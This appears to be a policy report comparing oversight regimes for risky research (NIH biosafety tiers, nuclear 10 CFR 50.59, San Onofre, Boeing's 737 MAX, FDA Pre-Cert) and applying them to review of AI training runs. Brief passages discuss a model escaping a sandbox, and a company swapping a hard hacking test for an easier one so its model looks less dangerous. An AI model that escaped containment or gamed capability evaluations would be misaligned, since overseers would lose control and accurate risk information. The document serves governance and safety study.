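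The researchers answered that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study with consent could not measure the real effect. They also said they had checked that every comment was harmless before posting it, but this did not stop the invented identities. According to 404 Media, the researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

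#### The university's response

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It at first opposed suppressing the results and called the risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish and that it would investigate. It also said the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

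The committee still accepted group applications after the dispute. Its guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), dates from September 2025, five months after the moderators' announcement. It lets researchers register a project for up to four years, or one experimental method for use in studies they have not yet planned in detail, which comes close to the umbrella Stanford refuses. Researchers must apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes", and the guide makes them responsible for checking. The committee registers group applications on the condition that no such change occurs, which gives it clearer grounds for complaint if one does. However, it would learn of a change beforehand only if the researchers recognised and reported it.

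## Biosafety registration and its reserved experiments

The University of Zurich's committee used one checklist to tell researchers when a project needed further review. US rules for genetic research specify more in advance by dividing experiments into six tiers. The tier determines who must approve an experiment and whether it can start before review.

The tiers come from the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, which NIH last revised in 2024. The Guidelines cover DNA and RNA that scientists have joined, synthesised or copied, and the cells, organisms and viruses that contain them. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) at the university or company doing the research carries out most of the reviews.

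An institution that receives NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules must follow the NIH Guidelines in all such research, even projects NIH does not fund, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. The Guidelines therefore apply to privately funded work that a Federalwide Assurance no longer covers. But an institution without NIH support can choose whether to follow them.

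### The six tiers

| Section | What must happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH Director and the IBC approve the work first, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a disease-causing bacterium resistance to an important drug, when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally |
| III-B | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC approve it first | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin |
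| III-C | The IBC and all other relevant regulators approve it first | A trial that gives patients a virus carrying a therapeutic gene |
| III-D | The IBC approves it first | Adding a gene to dengue virus |
| III-E | The researcher notifies the IBC on starting, and the IBC reviews the work afterwards | Creating a genetically altered mouse that needs only the lowest level of containment |
| III-F | Nothing, under the Guidelines | Buying that mouse from another laboratory |

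Researchers use two scales to find the right tier and precautions. Risk groups classify organisms by the danger they pose to healthy adults. Group 1 organisms are not associated with disease, while Group 4 organisms are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. Biosafety levels, also numbered from 1 to 4, describe the practices, equipment and building a laboratory needs. The two numbers often match, but the planned procedure can change the level. A laboratory may grow dengue virus, a Risk Group 2 organism, at Biosafety Level 2, but NIH recommends higher containment for infecting animals with it.

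Some experiments fit more than one tier. If any of those tiers is one of the top three (III-A, III-B or III-C), its rules apply. Cloning the botulinum toxin gene in a harmless laboratory bacterium therefore needs NIH's approval, even if most work with that bacterium is exempt. An experiment that fits III-F and also III-D or III-E is exempt, so it does not need ordinary committee review.

The top tier contains only the transfer of drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control. Once the NIH Director has approved an experiment of this type, the Office of Science Policy can approve an equivalent one under III-B if there are no substantive differences and no new information has changed the safety considerations. The first experiment of its kind therefore gets the most demanding review. An AI company could likewise reserve its most demanding review for the first training run of a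 new type, though it would have to define "equivalent" just as strictly.

Experiments that the other tiers do not mention fall into III-E, where researchers need only give notice to start work. This default is surprisingly permissive for experiments that nobody foresaw, and NIH acknowledges that the Guidelines "will never be complete or final". III-D reduces the risk by covering broad classes of work, including most experiments that alter a pathogen, those that use more than 10 litres of culture, and those with gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows).

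Giving notice at the start lets researchers begin without waiting, and a committee still reviews the work. This suits experiments in which a few weeks without review could do little harm. Many of the machine learning team's 200 jobs a month would finish before a committee met, so the notice would mainly serve as a record for later inspection.

### What a registration covers

Suppose a virologist wants to add marker genes to dengue virus and grow it in cell cultures. Her work is in III-D, so she sends the IBC a registration document with five pieces of information:

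- the source of the DNA
- the nature of the inserted sequences
- the host organism and the vector (the carrier that takes the DNA into it)
- any protein that she intends a foreign gene to produce
- the containment conditions

The researcher does not have to say how many experiments she will run or when. In practice, a registration usually covers a laboratory's line of work, so she could run dozens of experiments with the same virus, genes and containment. The registration is therefore a standing approval limited mostly by materials and precautions.

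The researcher would need an amendment to use a new source of DNA or a different host and vector. She would also need one to infect mice, because the procedure would expose staff to new risks and might need higher containment. She normally would not need one to repeat an experiment with a different growth time. If she wanted less containment than the Guidelines specify, her IBC generally could not approve the change alone, and NIH would have to approve it.

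These triggers suit exploratory work better than an IRB's do. The virologist can choose Tuesday's experiment based on Monday's result, as long as she keeps to the registered materials and conditions. Similarly, the machine learning team could register a starting model, training data, tools and a sandbox, and then vary the settings freely.

The Guidelines also define research as starting when the researcher introduces the DNA or RNA into an organism, cell or virus, so she can design a sequence on a computer before the IBC approves her work. An AI company would need an equally exact starting point, because its researchers often run short trials before the main training run, and a trial with a capable model might already be the risky part.

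If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end funding for its genetic research. NIH can also require the institution to get prior approval from NIH for any or all of its projects in this field. This removes the institution's standing approval without stopping its research. It is much easier to use than suspensions like those at Duke and Johns Hopkins, but it would give NIH many more experiments to review.

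### Who decides what is exempt

The Guidelines set out which classes of experiment are exempt. The NIH Director can exempt others that pose no significant risk to health or the environment, after public notice and a chance to comment, but individual researchers and IBCs cannot. A university therefore cannot attract researchers by exempting more work than its rivals. An AI company that writes its own list of exempt jobs can add to it, and may be tempted to do so when a deadline is near.

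Researchers still decide whether their own experiments fit the national list, and exempt work needs no registration. A researcher who misreads the list may therefore leave no record for the IBC to check. NIH lets institutions add their own procedures, and some universities require researchers to register exempt work. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers to register any experiment if they are unsure of its category.

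Registering exempt work means more forms for harmless experiments, the burden exemptions should remove. Registration would take much less work in machine learning, where software can record the model, data and tools each time a job starts, so a company could exempt a job from review and still keep a record of it.

### British programmes and American restricted experiments

Great Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 explicitly allow an organisation to notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, of a programme. The organisation first notifies HSE of the premises it will use, then assesses the risks of its work and assigns the work to one of four classes. Class 1 work, the least risky, needs no further notification. Class 2 work needs another notification, and work in classes 3 and 4 cannot start without HSE's consent.

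A laboratory can submit a single notification for a connected programme of work, such as several related projects at the same premises. It must tell the regulator about changes that could significantly affect the risks, and it cannot rely on a class 2 notification for work that moves into class 3. The British rules thus approve the premises and the work separately. The machine learning team could copy this by having one reviewer examine its sandbox and another examine its year of work on teaching models to refuse dangerous requests. The second reviewer would not need to study the network again unless a change to the work put new demands on it.

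US law goes further for select agents, the pathogens and toxins the government lists as severe threats to people, animals or plants. Under the federal select agent regulations, a laboratory must register before it possesses any of them. The registration lasts up to three years and specifies the agents, the location and the work. Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for restricted experiments. These include making DNA that carries the genes for the deadliest listed toxins. They also include giving a select agent drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if that could compromise control of a disease.

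Both classes closely resemble NIH's top two tiers, so the regulations require another approval for work that was already reserved. NIH avoids some duplication by deferring to the select agent regulators. For example, an experiment to make the 1918 influenza virus resistant to antiviral drugs belongs in III-A, but the select agent regulators would decide whether it could proceed.

The regulations also forbid laboratories from possessing the products of an unapproved restricted experiment. This rule would be especially useful for AI, because a trained model remains after the run ends and staff can copy it in minutes. If a company reviewed only training, a researcher who trained a dangerous model without approval could still keep it. A rule on possession would require the company to lock away or delete the model.

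### What is in force in October 2026

The 2024 NIH Guidelines still apply, but NIH plans to replace them. It launched an initiative to modernise biosafety oversight in September 2025 and published a draft policy in *Request for Comment* (2026) on 19 August 2026. The public can comment until 19 October, and the final policy would take effect six months after publication, so the new rules cannot apply before April 2027.

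The draft would extend coverage to natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease), and would cover fewer harmless experiments by dropping genetically modified plants. It would also replace the registration of each IBC with an assurance from the whole institution, which NIH would approve for up to four years. This assurance, unlike a Federalwide Assurance, would have to include links, where possible, to the institution's biosafety procedures, committee minutes and incident reports. Outsiders could then compare an institution's promises with some of what it had done.

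| | Guidelines in force | NIH's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Can work start on notice alone? | Yes, in III-E | No, all covered work needs prior approval |
| Default for unlisted work | Notice to the IBC at the start | Approval by the full IBC first |
| Can one IBC member approve work alone? | No | Yes, for listed lower-risk classes and minor amendments |
| How long does an approval last? | The institution decides | Up to three years, then a new registration |
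| Changes that need review | Changes to the registered work, such as a new source of DNA | Changes that could affect the original biosafety assessment |

NIH (2026) lists delegated review, in which one or more IBC members act for the whole committee, among the most significant proposed changes. The draft would allow delegated review for research with natural Risk Group 2 pathogens and well-characterised cell lines, among other classes. NIH says it wants to remove red tape for low-risk research, and delegation would probably shorten many reviews. But a scientist who can now create certain mice by simply notifying the IBC would have to wait for approval.

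Under another proposed rule, an IBC could not approve work with an emerging or artificial agent that had no risk group or recommended containment level until NIH had chosen one. The draft's definition of a novel agent specifically mentions organisms created using synthetic biology with AI. NIH would also decide the first request to handle a Risk Group 3 or 4 agent at lower containment, and IBCs could then approve later requests for work NIH had already allowed.

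The government has acted faster on research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. A presidential order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work of this kind. On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced a 2024 policy on research with potential for misuse. The new policy does not change the select agent regulations.

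It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Work with a biological agent meets this definition if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment. Work that might produce such an outcome is a reserved category, which can receive federal money only after a national review body has examined it and advised that it does not meet the definition. The review should normally take no more than 90 days.

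As of early October, little of this system is running. Agencies have until 18 October to set up the review body. The policy gives two different deadlines for their guidance, 120 days and 180 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter one, which falls on 17 November, and keeps potentially dangerous projects paused until NIH has set its own requirements. The reserved category exists in writing, but researchers cannot yet use it to restart paused projects.

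### Replacing a list with a definition

The July policy also moves from lists of agents towards judgements about risk. A list is easy to check, but it can miss dangerous experiments with unlisted organisms. The new definition covers any biological agent, so researchers have to predict what an experiment might do. The policy counts an outcome as a potential result if relevant experts would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". It excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

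Experts could easily disagree about where that line falls. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording could make the rules less clear. If an honest researcher and auditor can reach different answers, a false "no" is hard to prove, and cautious institutions may send harmless work for review.

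The policy tries to compensate by checking the screening. The lead researcher must declare in writing whether a proposal meets the definitions, and the institution must confirm the answer. Each year, the national body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers. A company that did the same for 200 machine learning jobs a month would check up to 50 of them. That is probably too many to review in full, but an auditor could feasibly check just whether the researcher classified each job correctly.

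Researchers must also keep evaluating their work after it starts. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The penalty gives them a reason to watch for such results, but it might also discourage some from running tests that could reveal them.

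The ban mostly excludes purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make an agent that meets the definitions. The White House will convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI, but the policy does not give the group power to approve model training.

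### Sorting AI jobs when the hazard is unknown

Some proposals for AI review take institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) as their model, but the IBC tiers depend on knowledge that AI researchers often lack. A virologist can look up the risk group of dengue virus before starting work, but a machine learning team has no list of what a model will be able to do after training, and the purpose of training it may be to find out. For example, a run intended to make a model better at fixing software could also make it better at breaking into software.

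Biology has this problem too, though less often. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had unexpectedly made mousepox virus much more lethal. It killed mice that were naturally resistant to the disease and some that had been vaccinated. The NIH Guidelines allow for such surprises. They suggest that the assessment of an organism with genes from several sources start with the highest risk group among those sources, and assume that each gene will work as it did in its original organism. They also warn that the combination may be more dangerous than any of its parts.

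An AI company can sort jobs by measured capability, tool access and network access instead of by a list of known agents. Before a job starts, the team can test how well the starting model hacks or answers dangerous questions about biology, and check whether the job lets the model run code, browse the web or reach other machines. The test scores would replace the risk group, and the network limits would replace the biosafety level.

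Under such a scheme, a job with a weak model, no tools and no internet connection could start on notice alone. A job that let a model with strong hacking skills run code would need prior approval, even if the researcher only wanted it to repair software. An untested model would go to the strictest tier until someone tested it, as NIH's draft would require for an organism without a risk group. The test would have to take place inside strong containment, since it might reveal a dangerous ability.

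This answers much of the objection, but measured capability is weaker evidence than a risk group. Scientists have handled many listed pathogens for decades, while a company may have had its newest model for a week. A poorly designed test can miss an ability that a better prompt or tool would bring out. The scores also describe the model before the job, and training may change the model's abilities.

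The team could partly solve this by testing during the run. Suppose the starting model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and the approval requires the run to pause if the figure reaches 20%. If the team tests a saved copy every six hours, the model could pass the limit just after a test and train for almost six more hours before anyone knew. Testing every hour would shorten that delay but cost more. The interval should therefore depend on how much damage the model could do before the next test, which depends on its tools and network access.

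Those two limits are easier to set than a limit on capability, because the company controls them directly and software can block a job that exceeds them. They still need testing, as OpenAI's DNS flaw of September 2026 showed. NIH's draft requires regular inspections of high-containment laboratories, and a sandbox also needs regular inspections, in which staff try to get out of it. A model with tools may try thousands of actions in a single run, so a gap that no researcher would find by chance can still matter.

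An approval based on these measurements would also need to expire much sooner than a biological one. Three years may suit a laboratory that keeps working with the same virus, but an AI team may change its starting model several times a year, and each new model makes the old scores obsolete. The approval should name the starting model and end when the team replaces it.

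## Nuclear plants: changes and experiments without prior approval

A US nuclear plant can run for more than 40 years, and its operator replaces equipment and rewrites procedures throughout, so its licence cannot end with every change. An AI team's approval, by contrast, might have to end whenever the team changes its starting model. Since 1962 a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, has let plant operators make many changes, and run tests and experiments, without first asking the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence is in effect a standing approval for a facility, and the rule sets its change triggers.

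### From the baseline to an amendment

The baseline for judging a change is the plant's final safety analysis report. It describes the equipment and how staff operate it, the accidents the plant must withstand, and the calculations showing that it would. An operator submits the report to get a licence and must then keep it up to date. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced most of the present rule, explains that operators should judge each proposal against the existing plant, not the plant as first licensed.

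The operator first screens the proposal. Any change to the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) needs a licence amendment. For other changes, the operator asks whether the proposal would affect a design function (roughly, a job that the safety report relies on the equipment to do), the way staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that it will work. For a test or experiment, the operator asks whether it would use equipment outside its design limits or in a way that conflicts with the report. If the answer is no, the operator can go ahead.

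The guidance also lets operators skip the full evaluation for changes that have no adverse effect on a design function. NRC staff defended this by arguing that a full evaluation would always find that such a change needed no amendment.

A proposal that does not pass the screen needs a written evaluation. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online copy of the rule, the operator must get a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

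1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of a safety equipment malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report has not evaluated
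6. create the possibility of a safety equipment malfunction with a result that the report has not evaluated
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
8. depart from the calculation methods that the report used to set the design or show that it was safe

"Consequences" here means radiation doses, including doses to control-room staff. As exceptions to the last item, an operator may adjust a method if the results are essentially the same or more cautious, or switch to another method the NRC has approved for the intended use.

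If a change meets any of the criteria, the operator can redesign it or apply for a licence amendment. If the operator applies, the NRC lets the public request a hearing, and its staff review the safety of the change. If the change meets none of the criteria, the operator can make it, but must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The operator must keep records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for five years.

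Operators screen about 475 proposals a year for each reactor, and only about five go on to an evaluation, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014). At the same rate, the machine learning team's 2,400 jobs a year would need about 25 written evaluations. But operators do the screening themselves, and NRC inspectors check only a sample of the results every three years.

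### A pump bearing and a cooling pipe

Suppose an operator wants to replace the bearings in a cooling pump, and the safety report describes the pump but not its bearings. The NRC uses this example to show that a part can matter even if the report leaves it out, so the operator must check whether the new bearings would affect the pump's performance. If they are equivalent to the old ones, the pump will work as the report assumes, so the change passes the screen and the operator can fit the bearings without a written evaluation.

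The operator also wants to reroute one of the pump's pipes, but calculations show that the new route would raise the stress in the metal above the engineering code's limit. The change fails the screen because the pipe has to carry cooling water during an accident. It also fails the evaluation, because the NRC treats stress above the code limit as more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. The operator would need an amendment to use this route, or it could add supports that bring the stress within the limit and then evaluate the new design.

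Some changes need an evaluation but no amendment. For example, an operator might replace a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one. The NRC would generally accept this as a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction if the new valve met the same requirements for quality and backup power, and if the safety report already covered the effects of any new way it could fail.

### Why the NRC allowed minimal increases

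Before the 1999 revision, an operator needed approval for any change that "may" increase the probability or consequences of an accident. Read strictly, this covered many trivial changes. Operators often read it more loosely. Thompson (1997) told the commissioners in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* that, in some areas, industry practice differed from what NRC staff expected.

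The NRC concluded that the strict reading had burdened operators without clearly improving safety. It had also built enough caution into its limits that a minimal increase in risk should not undermine its decision to license a plant. It therefore revised the rule to allow minimal increases and added the definitions that let operators screen out minor changes. It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", the old name for a change that needed approval, because people confused the need for approval with a judgement about safety.

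The revision also explicitly regulated calculation methods. Otherwise, an operator could adopt a more generous method, update its safety report, and then use the new figures to justify making a later change without approval.

"Minimal" has no single numerical definition. For radiation doses, most commenters on the draft favoured allowing an increase of up to 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory guideline. Suppose the guideline is 25 units and the calculated dose is 5. The first change could add 2 units, 10% of the gap of 20. The next would start from 7 and could add 1.8. After seven such changes, more than half of the original gap would be gone, although no single change had needed approval on these grounds. Under this formula, the dose would never pass the guideline, but considerable scope drift would be possible.

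The NRC may soon let operators make more changes without prior approval. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal that would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. Operators with an acceptable programme for testing their calculation methods could also make some changes to those methods that now need NRC review. The comment period closed on 31 August, and the presidential order behind the proposal directs the NRC to issue final rules by late November.

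### San Onofre's steam generators

Southern California Edison used the rule to replace the four steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. These are large heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils the water around them. The tubes also help keep radioactive material inside the plant. The new generators were the same height as the old ones but about 24 tons heavier, with 9,727 tubes each instead of 9,350.

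Edison needed amendments for some related changes to its technical specifications, such as new criteria for inspecting and repairing the tubes, and the NRC approved those in June 2009. Edison concluded that the rest of the project needed no amendment. Replacing steam generators without an amendment was common practice. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, 53 of the 65 US plants with steam generators had replaced them under the rule since 1989, and only six had done so after getting an amendment.

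On 31 January 2012, after 11 months of operation, a tube in one of Unit 3's new generators leaked, and staff shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that the leak exposed a member of the public to at most a tiny fraction of the annual radiation limit. But many tubes had worn by rubbing against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. Inspections also found unexpected wear in Unit 2, which was already shut for refuelling. Neither reactor restarted, and on 7 June 2013 Edison announced that it would close both permanently.

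The manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had miscalculated how steam and water would flow around the tubes, so the tubes were much closer to damaging vibration than its models predicted. Three senior NRC officials concluded in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) that Edison's evaluation under the rule could not have accounted for the error because nobody had recognised it. They pointed out that the rule only determines when an operator must ask the NRC for approval. Operators have to verify their designs separately beforehand, and the NRC cited Edison for failing to do that properly.

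#### Did Edison need an amendment?

The NRC's inspector general asked agency officials whether Edison had needed an amendment and got conflicting answers. The leader of the team that investigated the leak and a deputy regional administrator both thought it had not, but admitted that their sampling could have missed something. The acting director of the reactor office could not tell, because Edison might have left out items that needed screening or evaluation. A former deputy regional administrator believed that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would have rejected the design.

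The inspector general did not settle the question, but found "no assurance" that NRC inspectors had been right to accept Edison's conclusion in 2009, when they reviewed the steam generator paperwork as one of 35 items. Edison's screening omitted at least 14 changes to calculation methods. The baseline was also out of date. NRC staff found that Edison had made many changes to the old steam generators over 25 years without recording them in the safety report. The inspector general also examined 21 recent updates to such reports and found that NRC staff had reviewed only five within the required 90 days.

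In October 2015, NRC staff concluded in the *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* that Edison had not needed an amendment, although it had committed a minor violation by failing to document properly why it could use a different computer program for stress calculations. The decision answered a petition from Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, which had also complained that Edison told bidders to design the generators so that they would not need an amendment. The NRC saw nothing wrong with this, since a design that meets none of the criteria for requiring an amendment should not weaken the safety basis of the licence.

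The NRC's answer is reasonable if the operator's screening is complete, but Edison's was not. If Edison had applied for an amendment, NRC specialists would have reviewed the design before installation. They might have found the mistake, or they might have accepted Mitsubishi's calculations, as Edison did. The former official's belief that they would have rejected the design is informed, but he expressed it after the tubes had failed.

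### Classes of experiment at research reactors

Research reactors are closer to the machine learning team's situation because experiments are their main purpose. The same rule applies to them, and the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2021) lets them use the guidance for power plants where it fits. Their licences also typically require a safety committee to review each new experiment or class of experiments.

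Once the committee has approved a class of experiments, such as irradiating small samples of certain materials, staff can run more experiments of that kind without returning to it. A substantial change goes back to the committee, while a senior member of the reactor's staff can approve a minor one. If an experiment would meet one of the rule's eight criteria, the reactor needs a licence amendment as well as the committee's approval.

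### What could an AI team screen against?

To answer almost every question in the rule, the operator must compare a proposal with something it has already analysed, so it needs a detailed baseline of what the regulator judged safe. An AI team's baseline could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It would have to describe the starting models and their measured abilities, the sandbox and its monitoring, the accidents the team had considered, and the tests showing that each safeguard worked.

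The criterion on new types of accident would be easy to adapt. Suppose the team has analysed how a model might leak private data within the company, but not how it might attack outside computers. A job that gave the model web access would then need review, even if the researcher thought an attack very unlikely. The criterion on calculation methods would also be useful, because without it a company could replace a hard hacking test with an easier one and then report that its new model was no more dangerous than the last.

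The criteria on frequency would be much harder to apply to AI research. Engineers have long experience with pumps and valves, but nobody has decades of records on how often a model with particular skills escapes from a particular sandbox, so a researcher asked whether a job would cause "more than a minimal increase" in that risk could only guess. An AI version of the rule should therefore put more weight on whether a job weakens a barrier or creates a new type of accident.

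Training also changes the model itself, which is one of the main things the baseline describes. The NRC's treatment of cautious assumptions suggests a way to deal with this. If an operator's analysis assumed a higher value than the plant actually has, the NRC does not count a change as an increase as long as the new value stays below the assumed one. The AI team could similarly test its sandbox assuming it holds a model much better at hacking than any the team currently uses. The approval could then stay valid through several starting models, until one came close to the assumed hacking ability.

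This would require convincing evidence that the sandbox could contain a model that does not exist yet. Skilled human hackers could test the sandbox in its place, but they might miss weaknesses that such a model would find.

Screening also cannot reveal an error in the baseline. Edison compared its generators with incorrect calculations, and an AI researcher could similarly confirm that a job fits an approved sandbox without knowing the sandbox has a hole.

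## Approving the company: Boeing and the FDA's software pilot

When Southern California Edison decided that its new steam generators needed no licence amendment, it was judging its own obligations as a company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, goes further and lets some of a manufacturer's employees make official decisions on the government's behalf. The FDA spent five years testing a related idea for medical software, under which a company with good general practices would face less review of each product.

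### How the FAA delegates its decisions

Before an airliner can enter service, the FAA must find that its design meets the safety rules. Federal law lets the agency delegate much of this work to qualified people outside government, and large manufacturers do it under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

To get an ODA, a manufacturer must show that it has suitable staff and experience, and the FAA must approve its manual of procedures. The manufacturer then sets up a unit of its own employees, who decide whether their colleagues' test results and analyses show that the design complies. Their decisions count as the FAA's. For each new aircraft, the FAA chooses which decisions to keep and which to leave to the unit.

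An ODA is therefore a much stronger standing approval than a Federalwide Assurance, which leaves the decision on each study to an IRB. The case for an ODA is that the manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and the FAA could not hire enough specialists to check everything. But the unit's members represent the FAA while depending on the manufacturer for pay and promotion.

### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

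Boeing's 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft first certified in the 1960s, and the FAA approved it on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020). One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

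Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose when it was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes the sensor in use gave a false reading.

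#### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the design Boeing first described in its safety assessment, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing decided it also needed MCAS at low speed, where moving the stabiliser has less effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's transport safety committee, which investigated the first crash, reported both figures and found that Boeing had not fully considered what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. The software could move the stabiliser again after the pilots corrected the previous movement.

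Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots in both crashes had to work out what MCAS was doing while several of these alarms were going off.

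#### What the FAA knew

In a June 2020 timeline of the certification, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the stronger version of MCAS to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training told investigators that they did not. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

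In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

In a second report in February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, one weakness was that the guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models. This matters for any standing approval that a company extends by amendment, because reviewers may assume they already understand most of the design.

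Delegation explains only part of the failure. Even if FAA engineers had kept every decision about MCAS, they would have read a safety assessment with the old limit unless someone corrected it. The flight-test staff's knowledge shows that information could also get lost inside the FAA. But an international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA's limited involvement and poor awareness of MCAS had left it unable to assess Boeing's work independently. When an agency leaves a system to the manufacturer, fewer of its own staff are likely to notice an outdated number.

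Boeing's own unit was better placed to notice. The House committee's majority staff, whose report JURIST summarises, listed five main factors behind the accidents, including production pressure, a culture of concealment, and conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. An ODA depends on employees being willing to tell the government about problems that could delay their employer's product, and a procedures manual is poor evidence that they are.

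#### The 2020 certification law

Congress kept delegation but restricted it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, made several changes to how the FAA and manufacturers work together:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how a system works and can fail if it controls the aircraft without a command from the pilots. They must also report later changes to the design or analysis.
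- The FAA must review and validate assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features.
- The FAA must approve the individuals whom a manufacturer picks for its unit, and assign its own safety advisers to them.
- Manufacturers may not interfere with unit members' work for the FAA.

The disclosure rule is a change trigger that directly addresses what happened with MCAS. The second rule reserves a limited category of review for the FAA, which must do that part itself before it can delegate the rest. The other two rules address the conflict of interest, though the employees still work for the manufacturer.

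Two months after the law passed, the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approve designs and was short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). AIN (2021), an aviation news service, reported that the inspector general wanted the FAA to focus its oversight of ODAs where the risk was greatest. Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters that the FAA agreed to carry out all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

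### What the FDA appraised in Pre-Cert

The FDA's framework for medical devices dates from 1976, and manufacturers often need a new review before they make a significant change to a product. Developers can improve software or repair a security flaw much faster than that process allows. The agency responded in July 2017 by launching the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to find out whether it could rely more on what it knew about a company. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted an FDA official, O'Leary, describing the aim as replacing "an episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous".

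FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* sets out the four steps the full programme would have had. The FDA would appraise the company, then decide whether a given product needed review before sale. If it did, the review would be shorter than usual. After the product went on sale, its performance in real use would show whether it remained safe and effective.

The first step, which the FDA called an excellence appraisal, covered 12 areas, including leadership, staffing, risk management, testing and change control. FDA staff met people from across each company, from security engineers to customer service, and looked at measures such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a faulty update). They gathered 250 indicators and metrics from the companies, public comments and published research. According to the pilot's final report, the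 FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), measures of how well a company's processes worked over time were more informative than its written procedures alone.

Nine companies took part. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, reported that the FDA chose them from more than 100 applicants, and that they included Apple. The FDA enrolled no more than nine because a US agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more organisations.

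#### Testing it beside ordinary review

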